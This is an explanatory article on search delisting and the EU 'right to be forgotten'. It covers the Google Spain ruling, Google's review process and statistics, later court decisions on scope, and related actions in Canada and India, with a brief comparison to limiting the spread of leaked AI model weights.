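# Search delisting and added friction as partial recall, from the right to be forgotten to leaked AI model weights

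## What did the Google Spain ruling decide, and what does delisting leave in place?

Delisting removes a link from the results of searches for a person's name, but the page stays online and can appear in other searches. People in the European Union have had a right to request delisting since 13 May 2014, when the Court of Justice of the European Union decided *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (*Google Spain*). Lawyers and journalists call this right the "right to be forgotten". The name is misleading because delisting neither erases the page nor makes readers forget what they already know.

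Delisting is a form of partial recall, which means reducing access to information already released without retrieving or destroying every copy. It works by adding friction, which is any extra time, effort, skill, money or risk needed to find or obtain information that remains obtainable. Both ideas extend beyond personal data and could apply to the files of a leaked AI model.

### The notices and the complaint

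On 19 January and 9 March 1998 *La Vanguardia*, a daily newspaper with a large circulation in Catalonia, carried announcements of a real-estate auction that named Mario Costeja González. The auction was part of proceedings to recover social security debts, and Spain's Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs had ordered their publication to attract as many bidders as possible. The newspaper later put its archive online, and a Google search for Costeja's name produced links to both pages.

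In 2009 Costeja asked the newspaper *La Vanguardia* to take the material down, but it declined on the ground that the law justified the publication, according to *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v. Agencia Española de Protección de Datos*, a case summary on the Estonian human-rights site inimoigustegiid.ee. On 5 March 2010 he complained to the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD), the Spanish data protection regulator. He wanted *La Vanguardia* to remove or alter the pages, or to use the tools that search engines offer publishers for shielding data. He also wanted Google Spain or its American parent, Google Inc., to stop showing the links. He argued that the debt proceedings had ended years before and that mentioning them was now entirely irrelevant.

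On 30 July 2010, the AEPD rejected the complaint against the newspaper, because the ministry's order made the publication lawful, but upheld the complaint against Google. It reasoned that a search engine processes personal data separately from the original site, and so can owe its own duties to the person concerned even when a statute justifies keeping the information on that site. The notice could therefore stay on the newspaper's site, but Google had to stop directing people to it.

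### The court's reasoning

Google Spain and Google Inc. each challenged the decision before the Audiencia Nacional, a Spanish high court. The court joined the two actions and in February 2012 asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to interpret Directive 95/46/EC, the EU's 1995 data protection law. Search engines like Google's had appeared only after the directive was published, and nobody had settled how it applied to them.

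Most of the directive's duties fall on the "controller", the person or body that determines the purposes and means of processing personal data. Google argued that it was not a controller because its software handles everything on the web without distinguishing personal data from the rest, and the company has no knowledge of those data and no control over them. The Greek government similarly argued that search engines are intermediaries and become controllers only if they cache data for longer than is technically necessary.

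The court found that a search engine's work meets the directive's definition of processing. A search engine collects data, records and organises them in an index, stores them on servers and discloses them in lists of results, and the definition includes each of these operations. The court applied the definition even though the data were already public and Google left them unaltered. Because Google decides why and how this indexing happens, it is the controller. Google is therefore responsible for what its search engine does with a web page, separately from *La Vanguardia*'s responsibility for putting Costeja's name on it. Publishers can ask search engines to leave a page out, using a "noindex" code or an exclusion file called robots.txt, but the court held that a publisher's failure to do so does not release the search engine from responsibility.

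Google also argued that Spanish law did not apply to it, because Google Inc. ran the search engine from the United States and Google Spain only sold advertising. The court found the two activities inseparable because the advertising makes the search engine profitable and the ads appear on the same page as the results.

The most far-reaching part of the judgment concerns searches by name. Searching for a person's name produces what the court called a "structured overview" of the information about them on the internet, from which the searcher can build a more or less detailed profile. Without the search engine, that information could have been connected only with great difficulty, if at all. A reader might come across the auction notice while browsing the newspaper's archive, but a search for Costeja's name shows it to any employer or neighbour who looks him up, alongside other information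 about him. The court therefore concluded that listing a page under someone's name can interfere with privacy more seriously than the page itself does.

Google's best counterargument was that proportionality required people to send removal requests to the publisher, which chose to make the information public, can judge whether doing so was lawful, and has the most effective and least restrictive means of making it inaccessible. The court rejected this because other sites can easily copy what one website publishes and publishers are not always subject to EU law, so a person who first had to obtain erasure at the source would often get no effective protection. A publisher may also be able to rely on the directive's exemption for journalism, which did not appear to cover a search engine. Costeja could therefore have a valid claim against Google and none against the newspaper, as the AEPD had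 decided.

The court also set the standard for deciding a request. The directive required personal data to be adequate, relevant and not excessive for the purpose of the processing, and barred controllers from keeping data in identifiable form for longer than that purpose needed. From this the court inferred that initially lawful processing of accurate data can become unlawful over time. A search engine must remove a link from the results for a person's name when, in all the circumstances of the case, the information appears "inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant, or excessive" for the search engine's purposes. The person need not show that the link causes harm, and the search engine cannot refuse a request merely because the information is true.

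The court then held that, as a rule, a person's rights to privacy and data protection override both the search engine's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the information by searching that person's name. This does not apply where the public has a preponderant interest in access, for instance because of the person's role in public life. In Costeja's case, the court noted that the notices were sensitive for his private life and had been published 16 years earlier. It saw no particular reason why the public needed to find them by searching his name, but left that point for the Spanish court to confirm.

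The judgment does not set a number of years after which information stops being relevant, or list the roles that count as public life. It allows people to send their requests directly to the search engine, which must examine the merits. If the search engine refuses, they can go to the regulator or the courts. The company therefore makes the first decision in each case, and Google had to set up a review process to do this.

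### The right under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in 2018. Its Article 17, headed *Right to erasure ('right to be forgotten')*, entitles a person to obtain from a controller the erasure of data about them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the EU body that issues common guidance on the regulation, explained how this works for search engines in the EDPB's *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020). A request needs one of six grounds:

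- the data are no longer necessary for the purpose of the processing
- the person withdraws the consent on which the processing rested
- the person objects to the processing under Article 21
- the processing is unlawful
- a legal obligation requires erasure
- a provider collected the data while offering an online service to a child

Some of these grounds rarely matter for delisting. Consent is one, because people give it to the website that publishes the data and almost never to the search engine that indexes it. The first ground is closest to Costeja's case. The board's example of this ground is a company web page that still gives the contact details of someone who no longer works there.

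Article 17(3) allows a search engine to refuse to delist a result if the processing is necessary for freedom of expression and information, a legal obligation or public task, public health, archiving or research, or legal claims. The EDPB's *Search engine delisting* (2026), a short guide for search companies, describes freedom of expression as the most common exception and gives the example of a senior official who wants to delist an article about a recent corruption scandal in their own office.

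Article 21 of the GDPR, the right to object, shifted the burden of proving compelling grounds from the individual to the search engine. Under the old directive, a person who objected had to show "compelling legitimate grounds" relating to their particular situation. Under the GDPR, the person still has to point to a particular situation, such as a search result that hurts them when they apply for jobs, but the search engine must delist the result unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds for keeping it. The EDPB describes this as a presumption in the individual's favour.

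### What happens to the page

A search engine that grants a request for "erasure," the regulation's term, usually erases very little. Following one of Costeja's notices through a search engine helps show why.

1. A program called a crawler visits websites automatically, fetches their pages and follows the links on them to further pages. In this way it reaches the notice in *La Vanguardia*'s online archive.
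2. The search engine files the page in an index, which works much like the index at the back of a book. Under each word is a list of the pages that contain it, so the notice sits under "Costeja", under "González" and under the Spanish word for auction.
3. Someone types a query. The search engine looks up the words in the index and collects the pages that match.
4. It ranks those pages and displays the best matches as a list of links.

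Delisting acts on the last step, by leaving the link to the notice out of the list when a query contains Costeja's name. The entry stays in the index, and a query about property auctions in *La Vanguardia* in 1998 can still bring it up. The EDPB states that the data remain on the source website and in the search engine's index and cache.

Deindexing removes a page from a search engine's results for every query, and a publisher can do it with a noindex code. Deletion removes the information at its source. Costeja asked *La Vanguardia* either to delete the information from its pages or to do something roughly equivalent to adding a noindex code.

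| | Who can do it | Search for his name | Search for the auction without his name | The notice in the online archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delisting | Google | No link | Link can appear | Still there |
| Deindexing | Google, or *La Vanguardia* with a noindex code | No link | No link | Still there |
| Deletion | *La Vanguardia* | No working link | No working link | Gone |

Even deletion would have left the printed newspapers of 1998 in libraries, along with any copies that other websites had made.

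The AEPD had ordered Google to withdraw Costeja's data from its index and prevent future access to them, which, read literally, is closer to deindexing than to delisting. The court's ruling was narrower, covering only the results of a search for the person's name. Full erasure from the index remains possible in exceptional cases. For example, the EDPB says a search engine that stopped respecting publishers' robots.txt files would have a duty to erase the address of the page concerned entirely.

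### Practical obscurity

The idea that public information can deserve protection because it is hard to find is older than web search. American lawyers use the term "practical obscurity" for the protection this difficulty provides, and the leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989).

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) then held "rap sheets", summaries of arrests, charges, convictions and imprisonments, on more than 24 million people. A CBS news correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press used the Freedom of Information Act, which opens federal records to the public, to request the rap sheets of four members of the Medico family. A state crime commission had linked the family's company to organized crime. The FBI released the data on three of the four after they died but refused to release anything on the fourth,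 Charles Medico. The requesters replied that the events on a rap sheet are already public, so Medico had almost no privacy interest in a summary of them.

The justices disagreed. They saw a vast difference between facts that anyone could assemble "after a diligent search of courthouse files, county archives, and local police stations" and one computerized summary in a single place. They reasoned that if the information were freely available, nobody would need the Freedom of Information Act to get it. They also noted that the FBI kept a rap sheet until its subject turned 80, so a computer could preserve information that people would otherwise have forgotten long before then. They held that the act's privacy exemption covers the rap sheets of private citizens as a category.

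The European court later reasoned similarly about searches by name, finding that a compilation does harm that the scattered records do not. The remedies differed, however, because the FBI only had to withhold a file the public had never seen, while Google had to remove an item from a compilation the public was already using, after others had had years to read and copy that item. The American decision also interpreted a single statute, and the justices noted that it did not settle what the Constitution or the law of damages protects.

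In *The Case for Online Obscurity* (2013), published a year before *Google Spain*, the legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog and the information scientist Frederic Stutzman applied the idea to the internet. They argued that information online is obscure if it lacks one or more of four things people need to discover or understand it: search visibility, unprotected access (no password or privacy setting in the way), identification of the person concerned, and clarity to outsiders. Obscurity is therefore a matter of degree, and delisting provides only a modest amount. Costeja's notice stayed open to everyone, printed his name and was easy to understand. It lost only part of its search visibility, though Hartzog and Stutzman regard that as one of the most important factors, since without search a reader has to follow a chain of links or already know the address.

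They proposed obscurity as a compromise remedy that courts could order instead of removal. But they argued that information that could cause significant and irreparable harm once somebody finds it needs stronger protection, such as confidentiality or anonymity.

Not everyone accepts that obscurity is worth protecting. Hartzog and Stutzman cite the legal scholar Heidi Reamer Anderson, who considers its loss minor compared with the benefits of transparency, and several writers who believe that the internet has already eliminated practical obscurity. Computer security specialists distrust it because they design systems for the worst case and often assume that an attacker already has the information needed to get in. Much of this disagreement depends on who is searching. Delisting does little to stop a determined investigator, but it works better against a landlord who types in an applicant's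 name and reads the first few results.

Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger also interpreted the European ruling this way shortly after it came out. In *Google Can't Forget You, But It Should Make You Hard to Find*, they wrote that "the right to make information harder to find" would be a more accurate name for the right to be forgotten. Removing a link can make Costeja's debts harder to discover for people who never knew of them and harder to recall for people who once did, though it cannot make anyone forget them. Hartzog and Selinger expected skilled and determined searchers to find the information anyway, and the effort to deter "less committed folks". They also raised the milder option of pushing a page down the rankings instead of delisting it, and quoted the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's remark that the second page of results "might as well be in Siberia". These predictions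 about how people behave are plausible, but the essay offers no measurements to support them.

In later work, Hartzog and Selinger treat friction as something lawmakers can add on purpose. In *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity* (2015), they argue that government surveillance calls for deliberate inefficiency, either legal, such as a warrant requirement, or technical, such as strong encryption. In *On the Right to Obscurity* (2026), they now define obscurity as the protection people have when information about them is hard "for some people", though not necessarily for everyone, to get hold of or read correctly.

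### Copied files and model weights

Model weights are the numbers, stored in files, that a trained AI model needs to run. Anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run the model without going through its developer. Escaped weights are weights outside the developer's control against its wishes, through a leak, a theft or a withdrawn release. A hosting platform, which stores files for others to download, can delete its copy of escaped weights, and a search engine can deindex the pages that link to them. Neither step removes copies people have already saved on their machines.

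Web pages, like model weights, are easy to copy, and some of the people who hold copies are beyond the reach of the law. The Court of Justice of the European Union therefore acted on the search engine that leads people to the material. Whether this approach would work for weights depends partly on who wants them. Someone who looks up a neighbour may never notice that a link is missing, but someone who wants a particular model already knows that it exists and is looking for it. It also depends on the harm, because Hartzog and Stutzman's reservation about obscurity would apply to any model that a single user could use to do irreparable damage.

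## How does Google decide and carry out a delisting request?

Google opened an online form for delisting requests in late May 2014, about two weeks after the *Google Spain* ruling. In the first two months, people asked it to delist roughly 282,000 URLs. Because the ruling left much of the balancing to search engines, Google set up an advisory council of academics, regulators, media producers, technologists and civil society representatives to propose criteria for difficult cases.

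Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues (2019) described in *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* how Google handled delisting requests in the five years to 31 May 2019. They all worked for Google and could use its internal records. To protect requesters, they did not publish the delisted URLs or the detailed reasons for verdicts, so outsiders cannot check whether reviewers applied the criteria consistently.

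### From form to verdict

One request in their study resembles Costeja's. A Spanish government page carried a notice summoning someone to city hall over a tax debt, and that person asked Google to delist three URLs leading to it.

The form is open to people in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. Requesters must send a document that verifies their identity, though it need not be a government ID. They list the exact URL of each page, because Google decides on each URL separately and can grant part of a request. They also explain how each page relates to them and why Google should delist it, and give the search terms that should no longer bring it up. According to Google's *Right to be Forgotten Overview*, the search term is normally the person's full name, but people can also ask about a nickname if they explain how it is linked to their identity.

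According to Bertram and colleagues, at least one reviewer then examined each request, and software played no part in the decision. Reviewers considered four criteria.

Google first checks whether a request is valid. The request must give exact URLs, and the requester must have a connection to a European country. Of the requests filed after reviewers began labelling them in January 2016, Google rejected 25.8% without judging the privacy claim because the requester had made a mistake, such as naming a page that was not in Google's index or entering "facebook.com" instead of a particular profile.

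Reviewers next check that the requester is not an impostor. They also check whether the requester is a minor, a politician, a professional or a public figure, since the public may have more reason to know about a politician than about a private individual.

They then consider the content. Information about a violent crime may matter to the general public, and information about someone's business may matter to potential customers. Sensitive private details count in favour of delisting, though less if the requester agreed to their publication.

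The last criterion is the source. Unlike a blog or forum post, a government page may reflect an official decision to inform the public.

The source of the tax notice counted against delisting, but Google delisted all three URLs. Bertram and colleagues do not give Google's reasons. Spanish authorities publish such notices to reach a missing person about a decision that affects them, so one reason may be that strangers who search for that person's name have little need to see the notice.

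Another requester asked Google to delist a 2015 government page about the prison sentence they had received for managing several companies while under a bankruptcy order. Google refused because a government body had published the information and it was highly relevant to the requester's profession. Both requests concerned government pages, so the content probably explains the different outcomes. Anyone thinking of doing business with the second requester would have good reason to want to know about the sentence.

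Google also reached opposite decisions on two news articles. One was an interview with a survivor of a terrorist attack. Content that the requester supplied normally counts against a request, and Google treated the interview as self-authored. It still delisted the article because the survivor was a minor and the content was sensitive. The other article reported that someone with a significant position at a major company had received a long prison sentence for attempted fraud. Google kept that link because the crime was serious and relevant to the person's work.

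Google may still consider an old conviction relevant. Its *Requests to delist content under European privacy law* gives the example of a request on behalf of someone sentenced in 2006 to seven years in prison for rape and sexual abuse, with three victims. Google refused to delist four of the five news articles, citing the severity of the crime, the sentence and the time since it ended, and asked for more information about the fifth.

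### What happens after the verdict

Google emails the requester its decision, with a brief explanation if it refuses. If it agrees, it delists the page on its European sites, and on its other sites for searches from the requester's country, according to Google's *European privacy requests Search removals FAQs*.

Google sometimes refers the requester to another remedy. When one person asked it to delist their Facebook profile, reviewers recommended Facebook's privacy settings, which can limit a profile's visibility in every search engine. Another person had published a picture of themselves that a different site copied. This person had no such settings to use, so Google delisted the copy.

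The publisher of the page has no formal part in this process, and Google now tells it less about the outcome than it once did. When Google began sending notices, it told website owners which of their pages it could no longer show for certain searches, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Webmaster Tools Now Notifying Webmasters Of Right To Be Forgotten Removals*. By February 2024 it had stopped listing the URLs, according to the same site's *Google Removed Details From Right To Be Forgotten EU Takedown Notices* (2024). Publishers now learn at most that someone made a request. This protects requesters, because a list of delisted pages can help others identify them, but an editor who does not know which article Google has delisted cannot argue that it still matters.

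Reviewers don't have the publisher's side, so they depend heavily on what the requester tells them. A businessman convicted of benefit fraud once sent Google documents that appeared to confirm his acquittal, and reviewers delisted 150 URLs. He later asked Google to delist pages about another conviction, for fabricating court documents about that acquittal. Reviewers rechecked his earlier documents, found they were forged and reinstated all 150 URLs.

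In another case, a person with two recent convictions for domestic violence told Google that the first was "spent", meaning it no longer counted against them under local law. They attributed every page in the request to that conviction and left out the second, which was not spent. Reviewers found out and refused the request. Bertram and colleagues offer both cases as evidence that manual review catches fraud. But the forgery had worked until the businessman drew attention to it himself, and the researchers could not count forgeries that nobody noticed.

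### How often Google agrees

In the five years that Bertram and colleagues studied, 502,648 requesters asked Google to delist 3,231,694 URLs, and Google delisted 44.5% of them. The median decision took 85 days in the first two months, while reviewers worked out what counted as irrelevant or excessive, and 6 days after January 2017.

The rate varied greatly with who was asking and where the page was. These figures cover January 2016 to May 2019:

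| Requester or type of page | URLs requested | Share delisted |
|---|---|---|
| Minors | 104,976 | 77.2% |
| Private individuals | 1,582,249 | 46.5% |
| Public figures outside government | 74,602 | 37.7% |
| Government officials and politicians | 65,933 | 13.2% |
| Companies | 40,575 | 0.0% |
| Social media pages | 242,503 | 52.9% |
| Directory pages | 295,349 | 52.8% |
| News pages | 341,821 | 34.5% |
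| Government pages | 44,380 | 19.1% |

Reviewers who followed the criteria would be expected to produce these differences. The differences are weaker evidence that the reviewers judged individual cases well, because Google's own reviewers assigned the labels while deciding the requests.

The kinds of pages people wanted delisted also depended on local publishing habits. In Italy and the United Kingdom, where newspapers more often name people in crime stories, news pages made up 33.0% and 26.2% of the URLs submitted. In Germany and France, where the press tends to anonymize them, the shares were 10.5% and 12.1%. Government pages made up an unusually high 10.4% of the URLs submitted from Spain, probably because Spanish law requires the government to publish notices like the one about the tax debt.

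Requests about directory sites, which list people's addresses and telephone numbers, fell steeply after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Eighty percent of the directory sites that had attracted requests before then attracted none afterwards. Bertram and colleagues checked the 500 most-requested of these sites and found that only 54.6% were still online. They think the GDPR was the likely cause. If so, many of these pages had gone offline because of the law, and people no longer had to ask Google to hide them.

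Most requesters (74.7%) submitted five URLs or fewer. The 1,000 most active requesters, mostly law firms and reputation management agencies, accounted for 16.3% of the requested URLs and 23.4% of the delisted ones. These shares imply that Google delisted about 64% of the URLs they submitted, compared with about 41% for everyone else. Professional help may explain some of the gap, because a law firm is less likely to submit an incomplete URL and knows which arguments reviewers look for. Professionals may also choose stronger cases, and the published figures don't show how much each factor contributes.

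Use of the form has grown since the study. People submitted about 68,000 URLs a month in the year to mid-February 2025, up from an average of about 47,000 between January 2015 and May 2019. By mid-February 2025, Google had received 1,728,375 requests covering 6,809,234 URLs. It had delisted 3,028,798 URLs, or 51.3% of those it had decided on, and declined to delist 2,876,931. Most of the remaining 900,000 or so were waiting for a decision or for more information from the requester.

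Google also seems to agree to delist URLs more often than it used to. Subtracting the 2019 study's totals from the newer ones suggests that it delisted roughly 60% of the URLs it ruled on after May 2019. The comparison is approximate, partly because Google later found a counting error and cut its total by 65,063 URLs, according to its *Search removals under European privacy law visible changes*.

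A change in what people ask about could explain part of the rise. Four Swedish sites, mrkoll.se, ratsit.se, birthday.se and krimfup.se, are now among the ten from which Google has delisted the most URLs, and none of them was among the 20 most-requested sites in the 2019 study. Google has delisted about 75% of the URLs people submitted from these four sites, but that is only about 116,000 URLs, too few to explain most of the increase. Changes in the law may also have contributed.

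### How later rulings changed the test

The first major change came in September 2019, when the Court of Justice of the European Union decided *GC and Others* (C-136/17). EU law forbids processing sensitive data, such as information about a person's health, religion, political opinions or sex life, unless a narrow exception applies. It also restricts processing data about criminal offences. Search engines index such information constantly, so a literal reading of these rules would have made much of their ordinary work illegal.

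Google refused delisting requests from four people in France, and the French regulator declined to overrule it. One was a politician who appeared in a satirical photomontage about an alleged relationship. Another had been a public relations officer for the Church of Scientology. The third had been investigated in a case about political party funding, and the fourth had been convicted of sexually assaulting children.

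The court held that the rules on sensitive data apply to search engines, but only once someone asks for delisting, so Google does not have to screen the web in advance. When Google receives a request about sensitive data, it must in principle delist the link. It can refuse if an exception applies, for example because the person has manifestly made the information public, though the person may still object on grounds specific to their situation. It can also refuse if the link is strictly necessary to protect the freedom of information of people who might search for that name. This standard is harder for Google to meet than the general balancing in *Google Spain*.

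One of Google's published refusals involves both points. A Bulgarian politician asked Google to delist 11 news articles and blog posts about allegedly illegal professional conduct. Some of the material mentioned the politician's sexual orientation, which is sensitive data, but the politician had already written about it in a book. Google refused because of the politician's current public role. Under *GC and Others*, the book could lift the ban on processing the sensitive data, and the public role would help justify keeping the links.

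The court also dealt with outdated reports of criminal proceedings, such as an article about a charge that ended in acquittal. A search engine must consider the seriousness of the offence, the outcome, the time that has passed, the person's role in public life and the consequences for them. Even if it may keep the old link, it must rearrange the results so that pages with the current legal position appear first. This gives reviewers an alternative to granting or refusing a request and resembles Hartzog and Selinger's idea of moving a page down the rankings.

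In July 2020 the EDPB adopted the final version of its Guidelines 5/2019, which took *GC and Others* into account. Under the guidelines, it counts in favour of delisting if, for example, the person has no role in public life, the information concerns their private life and not their work, or a court has found it to be libel or hate speech. It also counts if the page presents something false as a verified fact, or if it concerns a minor offence committed long ago and still harms the person. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the national regulators who review refusals wrote them together.

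The EDPB gave search engines a shorter checklist in June 2026. It advises them to ask whether the information is still necessary and correct. It also says data collected when the person was a child usually warrants delisting, which helps adults as well as the minors in Google's statistics.

*TU and RE* (C-460/20), decided in December 2022, concerned requests to delist pages that the requesters said were false. A man who held senior positions in several investment companies, and his partner, wanted Google to delist articles criticising the companies' investment model. They also objected to thumbnail photographs of themselves with a luxury car and aircraft. Other publications had accused the website that published the articles of trying to blackmail companies with negative coverage. Google replied that it could not tell whether the articles were accurate. The German court hearing the case asked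 whether such requesters first had to obtain a ruling against the publisher.

The Court of Justice has ruled that someone who claims a page is false must provide the evidence they can reasonably be expected to find. If that evidence shows that the information, or a significant part of it, is manifestly inaccurate, the search engine must delist the link. The search engine does not have to investigate the claim, and it may leave the link in place if the inaccuracy is not obvious from the evidence. The person can then go to a regulator or a court, and once the search engine knows of such proceedings, it must add a warning to the search result. It must also assess thumbnail photographs separately from the article, because searchers see them without the article's context.

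Under the ruling, people don't have to sue a publisher who may be anonymous or abroad. But the outcome then depends heavily on documents, which can mislead, as Google found with the forged acquittal.

### Who reviews Google's judgment

Many people object to this system because a private company decides what the public has an interest in finding. Google does not hear the publisher's side, gives only a brief explanation when it refuses, and releases only anonymized summaries of a few decisions. Eighty academics signed a public letter asking for more data on what search engines delist.

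If Google refuses a request, regulators and courts can overrule it and order it to delist. Regulators sometimes take up a case themselves. The Austrian authority, for instance, asked Google to delist 12 URLs about a fraternity invitation that had quoted prohibited nationalist lyrics. Prosecutors had dropped the case against the person concerned. Google agreed to the request because that person had been a student at the time and was not involved in politics.

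*Delisting request made to internet search engine*, a 2022 case study from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes a complaint to the regulator about an unnamed search engine that had refused to delist two URLs because they concerned the requester's professional life. The requester said the pages were defamatory and later added a third. During the complaint, the search engine delisted all three, but only in Ireland, and the requester continued to press for delisting across Europe.

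The regulator sided with the search engine. Because the requester had never sued the publishers, the regulator could not definitively decide whether the content was defamatory. Most of the disputed material was a blog post and readers' comments, which anyone would recognise as opinion and not verified fact, and the requester still worked in the same field. The website's operator had taken the pages down by the time the regulator dismissed the complaint. The complaint had also led to a partial delisting, which the original request had not.

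Review by regulators and courts mainly corrects refusals. Requesters know when Google has refused them and have a reason to complain. When Google delists a page it should have kept, the requester has no reason to object, the publisher may not know which page is affected, and readers who never saw the link won't notice that it is gone. Regulators and courts therefore protect much better against Google undervaluing someone's privacy than against Google undervaluing the public interest.

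### The Milan order of October 2026

A person also needs to understand the reasons for a refusal to challenge it. In October 2026 the Milan court ruled on this problem in a collective action that members of Algopolio, an Italian digital rights association, brought against three Google companies. Telecompaper's *Milan court orders Google to overhaul 'right to be forgotten' process*, citing the news agency ANSA, reports that the court found Google's overly standardised, automated replies did not adequately comply with Articles 17 and 21 of the GDPR.

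The court gave Google until 15 November 2026 to change its procedure. Requesters must be able to attach supporting documents, and anyone refused must get understandable reasons specific to their case (D'Enrico, 2026, *Diritto all’oblio, Google deve cambiare procedura*). Google faces a penalty of 20,000 euros for each day of delay.

Both changes make it easier to use the rights the Court of Justice had already recognised. *TU and RE* requires people to prove that a page is inaccurate, which is difficult if they cannot submit documents with their request. Google accepted documents in at least some earlier cases, including the forged acquittal, but the order would let every requester submit them from the start. If Google gave specific reasons, people would also know whether to correct a mistake in the request, find better evidence or go to the regulator.

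Google said it disagreed with the decision and would appeal. In Sky TG24's *Diritto all'oblio, Tribunale Milano accoglie azione contro Google* (2026), a spokesperson said dedicated teams examine each case meticulously and the process is rigorous, fair and lawful. This may be consistent with the court's finding, because a person can study a request carefully and still send a standard reply. Barbara Randazzo, a lawyer for the claimants, read the decision more broadly, as requiring the procedure itself to be individualised and not automated.

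It is unclear whether Google met the deadline. On 30 November, two weeks after it passed, *Puoi davvero cancellare il tuo passato da Internet?* (Coraggio, 2026) introduced a podcast episode on the ruling and listed greater transparency, attached documents and reasoned replies as its main points. The introduction does not mention whether Google had made the changes, started to incur the daily penalty or filed its appeal.

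## Where does a delisting stop applying?

A delisting covers searches for one person's name, on one search engine, from certain countries. A searcher who changes any of these may still see the link.

The easiest way to get around a delisting is to change the search term, but this only works for people who already know something about the story. A neighbour who half remembers an old court case may need only the town and the offence to find it, while an employer who has only a name from an application has no other terms to try.

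### Country versions and the searcher's location

When delisting began, Google ran a separate version of its search engine for each country, such as google.fr for France, and removed links only from the European versions. It normally redirected a person in Paris who typed google.com to google.fr. But all the versions drew on the same index, so anyone who knew they could switch to a non-European version could see a delisted link with one extra step.

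On 21 May 2015, the president of the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), the French data protection authority, gave Google formal notice to apply delistings to every version of its search engine worldwide. Google refused. After the deadline, it offered to hide delisted links from anyone whose IP address suggested they were in the requester's country, whichever version they used. The CNIL considered this insufficient and fined Google 100,000 euros on 10 March 2016.

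Google introduced location-based delisting that month anyway and applied it to past delistings too. Its *Adapting our approach to the European right to be forgotten* explains the change with the example of a John Smith in the United Kingdom. People in the UK would no longer see his delisted link on any version of Google Search, including google.com, while people elsewhere, such as in France, could still find it on google.com and other non-European versions.

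Most of that gap closed in October 2017, when Google began choosing the country version by the searcher's location instead of the web address (Kao, *Making search results more local and relevant*, 2017). In April 2025, Google said it would start redirecting its national addresses to google.com because they were no longer necessary (*Here's an update on our use of country code top-level domains*, 2025).

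For a link delisted at the request of someone in France, searchers would have had to do the following to see it:

| | Searcher in Paris | Searcher in Berlin | Searcher in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2014 to March 2016 | Use google.com | Use google.com | Search as usual |
| March 2016 to October 2017 | Appear to be outside France and use google.com | Use google.com | Search as usual |
| Since October 2017 | Appear to be outside Europe | Appear to be outside Europe | Search as usual |

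A searcher can appear to be in another country by using a virtual private network (VPN), a service that routes internet traffic through a computer elsewhere. VPNs are easy to install, but people looking up an acquaintance would first have to suspect that a link was missing.

### What *Google v CNIL* decided

Google challenged the fine before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) where a delisting must apply. The CJEU answered on 24 September 2019 in *Google LLC v Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL)*.

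The court agreed with the CNIL that worldwide delisting would fully achieve the law's aim, since people outside the EU who find a link can still affect the life of someone inside it. EU legislators could therefore require worldwide delisting, but the court found that they had not done so. Many countries do not recognise a right to delisting or take a different approach to it, and the balance between privacy and access to information varies around the world. The GDPR strikes that balance only for the EU. It also gives regulators no procedure for cooperating on delistings beyond the EU's borders.

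A search engine must, in principle, delist on its versions for all EU member states, not only the requester's own. The court recognised that the public's interest in a page may differ between member states and expected national regulators to settle such differences together. A delisting can still be narrower, as in the Irish complaint in which a search engine hid three pages only in Ireland.

The court also required a search engine's measures to "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" people in the EU from reaching the link through a search for the name. It took this standard from its copyright judgments, including *UPC Telekabel Wien*, which concerned an order to block a website offering pirated films. The wording suggests that friction can be enough, and that a search engine may meet the standard even if a determined person with a VPN still gets through. The judges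 left it to the French court to check whether Google's measures were sufficient.

EU law neither requires nor prohibits worldwide delisting, so a national regulator or court may order it after weighing privacy against freedom of information under national standards. The French regulator, the CNIL, relied on this point to defend its fine against Google, but the Conseil d'État annulled the fine on 27 March 2020 (Blocman, 2020, *Annulment of CNIL's demand that Google apply de-referencing*). No French legislation allowed the CNIL to order delisting beyond the territory covered by EU law, and the CNIL had not weighed the competing rights before finding that Google had broken the rules.

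This leaves national authorities less power than the CJEU's wording might suggest. An authority that wants a worldwide order needs a basis in national law and must itself weigh privacy against freedom of information, whereas the CNIL had demanded that Google delist worldwide whenever it granted a request. Google says it does not apply European delistings to its services for countries outside the EU.

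### Canada and India

Someone who wants a link delisted outside Europe has to rely on the law of the country where people are searching, and in Canada that law is still unsettled. In 2017 a person complained to the privacy commissioner that searches for their name brought up old news articles about a criminal charge. According to CADE's *Canada's privacy watchdog recommends Google remove sensitive search results*, the charge was for not disclosing that they had HIV, and the authorities had quickly dropped it because there was no risk to public health. The complainant said the articles had led to physical assault, social stigma and lost job opportunities.

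In August 2025 the commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, found that Google had violated Canada's private-sector privacy law by continuing to show the articles. He concluded that Canadians have a right to get a search result delisted when it creates a serious risk of harm that outweighs the public interest in finding it by searching the person's name (Khan, 2025, *Investigation into Google sparks privacy commissioner's finding*). This right is narrower than the European one, which does not require the person to show harm.

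Google did not follow the commissioner's recommendation to delist the articles, and the commissioner cannot issue binding orders. On 28 August 2026, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada announced in *Notice of application filed with Federal Court* (2026) that it had asked the court to enforce the recommendation. Google welcomed the case, arguing in The Canadian Press' *Privacy watchdog takes Google to court* (2026) that the courts should define any such right and balance it against freedom of expression. Unless the court orders the delisting or Google changes its mind, anyone who searches for the person's name can find the articles without a workaround.

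On 29 May 2026, a judge of the Delhi High Court in India ordered search engines, including Google, to stop certain court records and news articles from appearing in searches by name "across all platforms and domains". The judge called this de-indexing, but it is closer to delisting because it affects only searches by name. Read literally, the order also covers searches made outside India, which would make it broader than what the CJEU requires.

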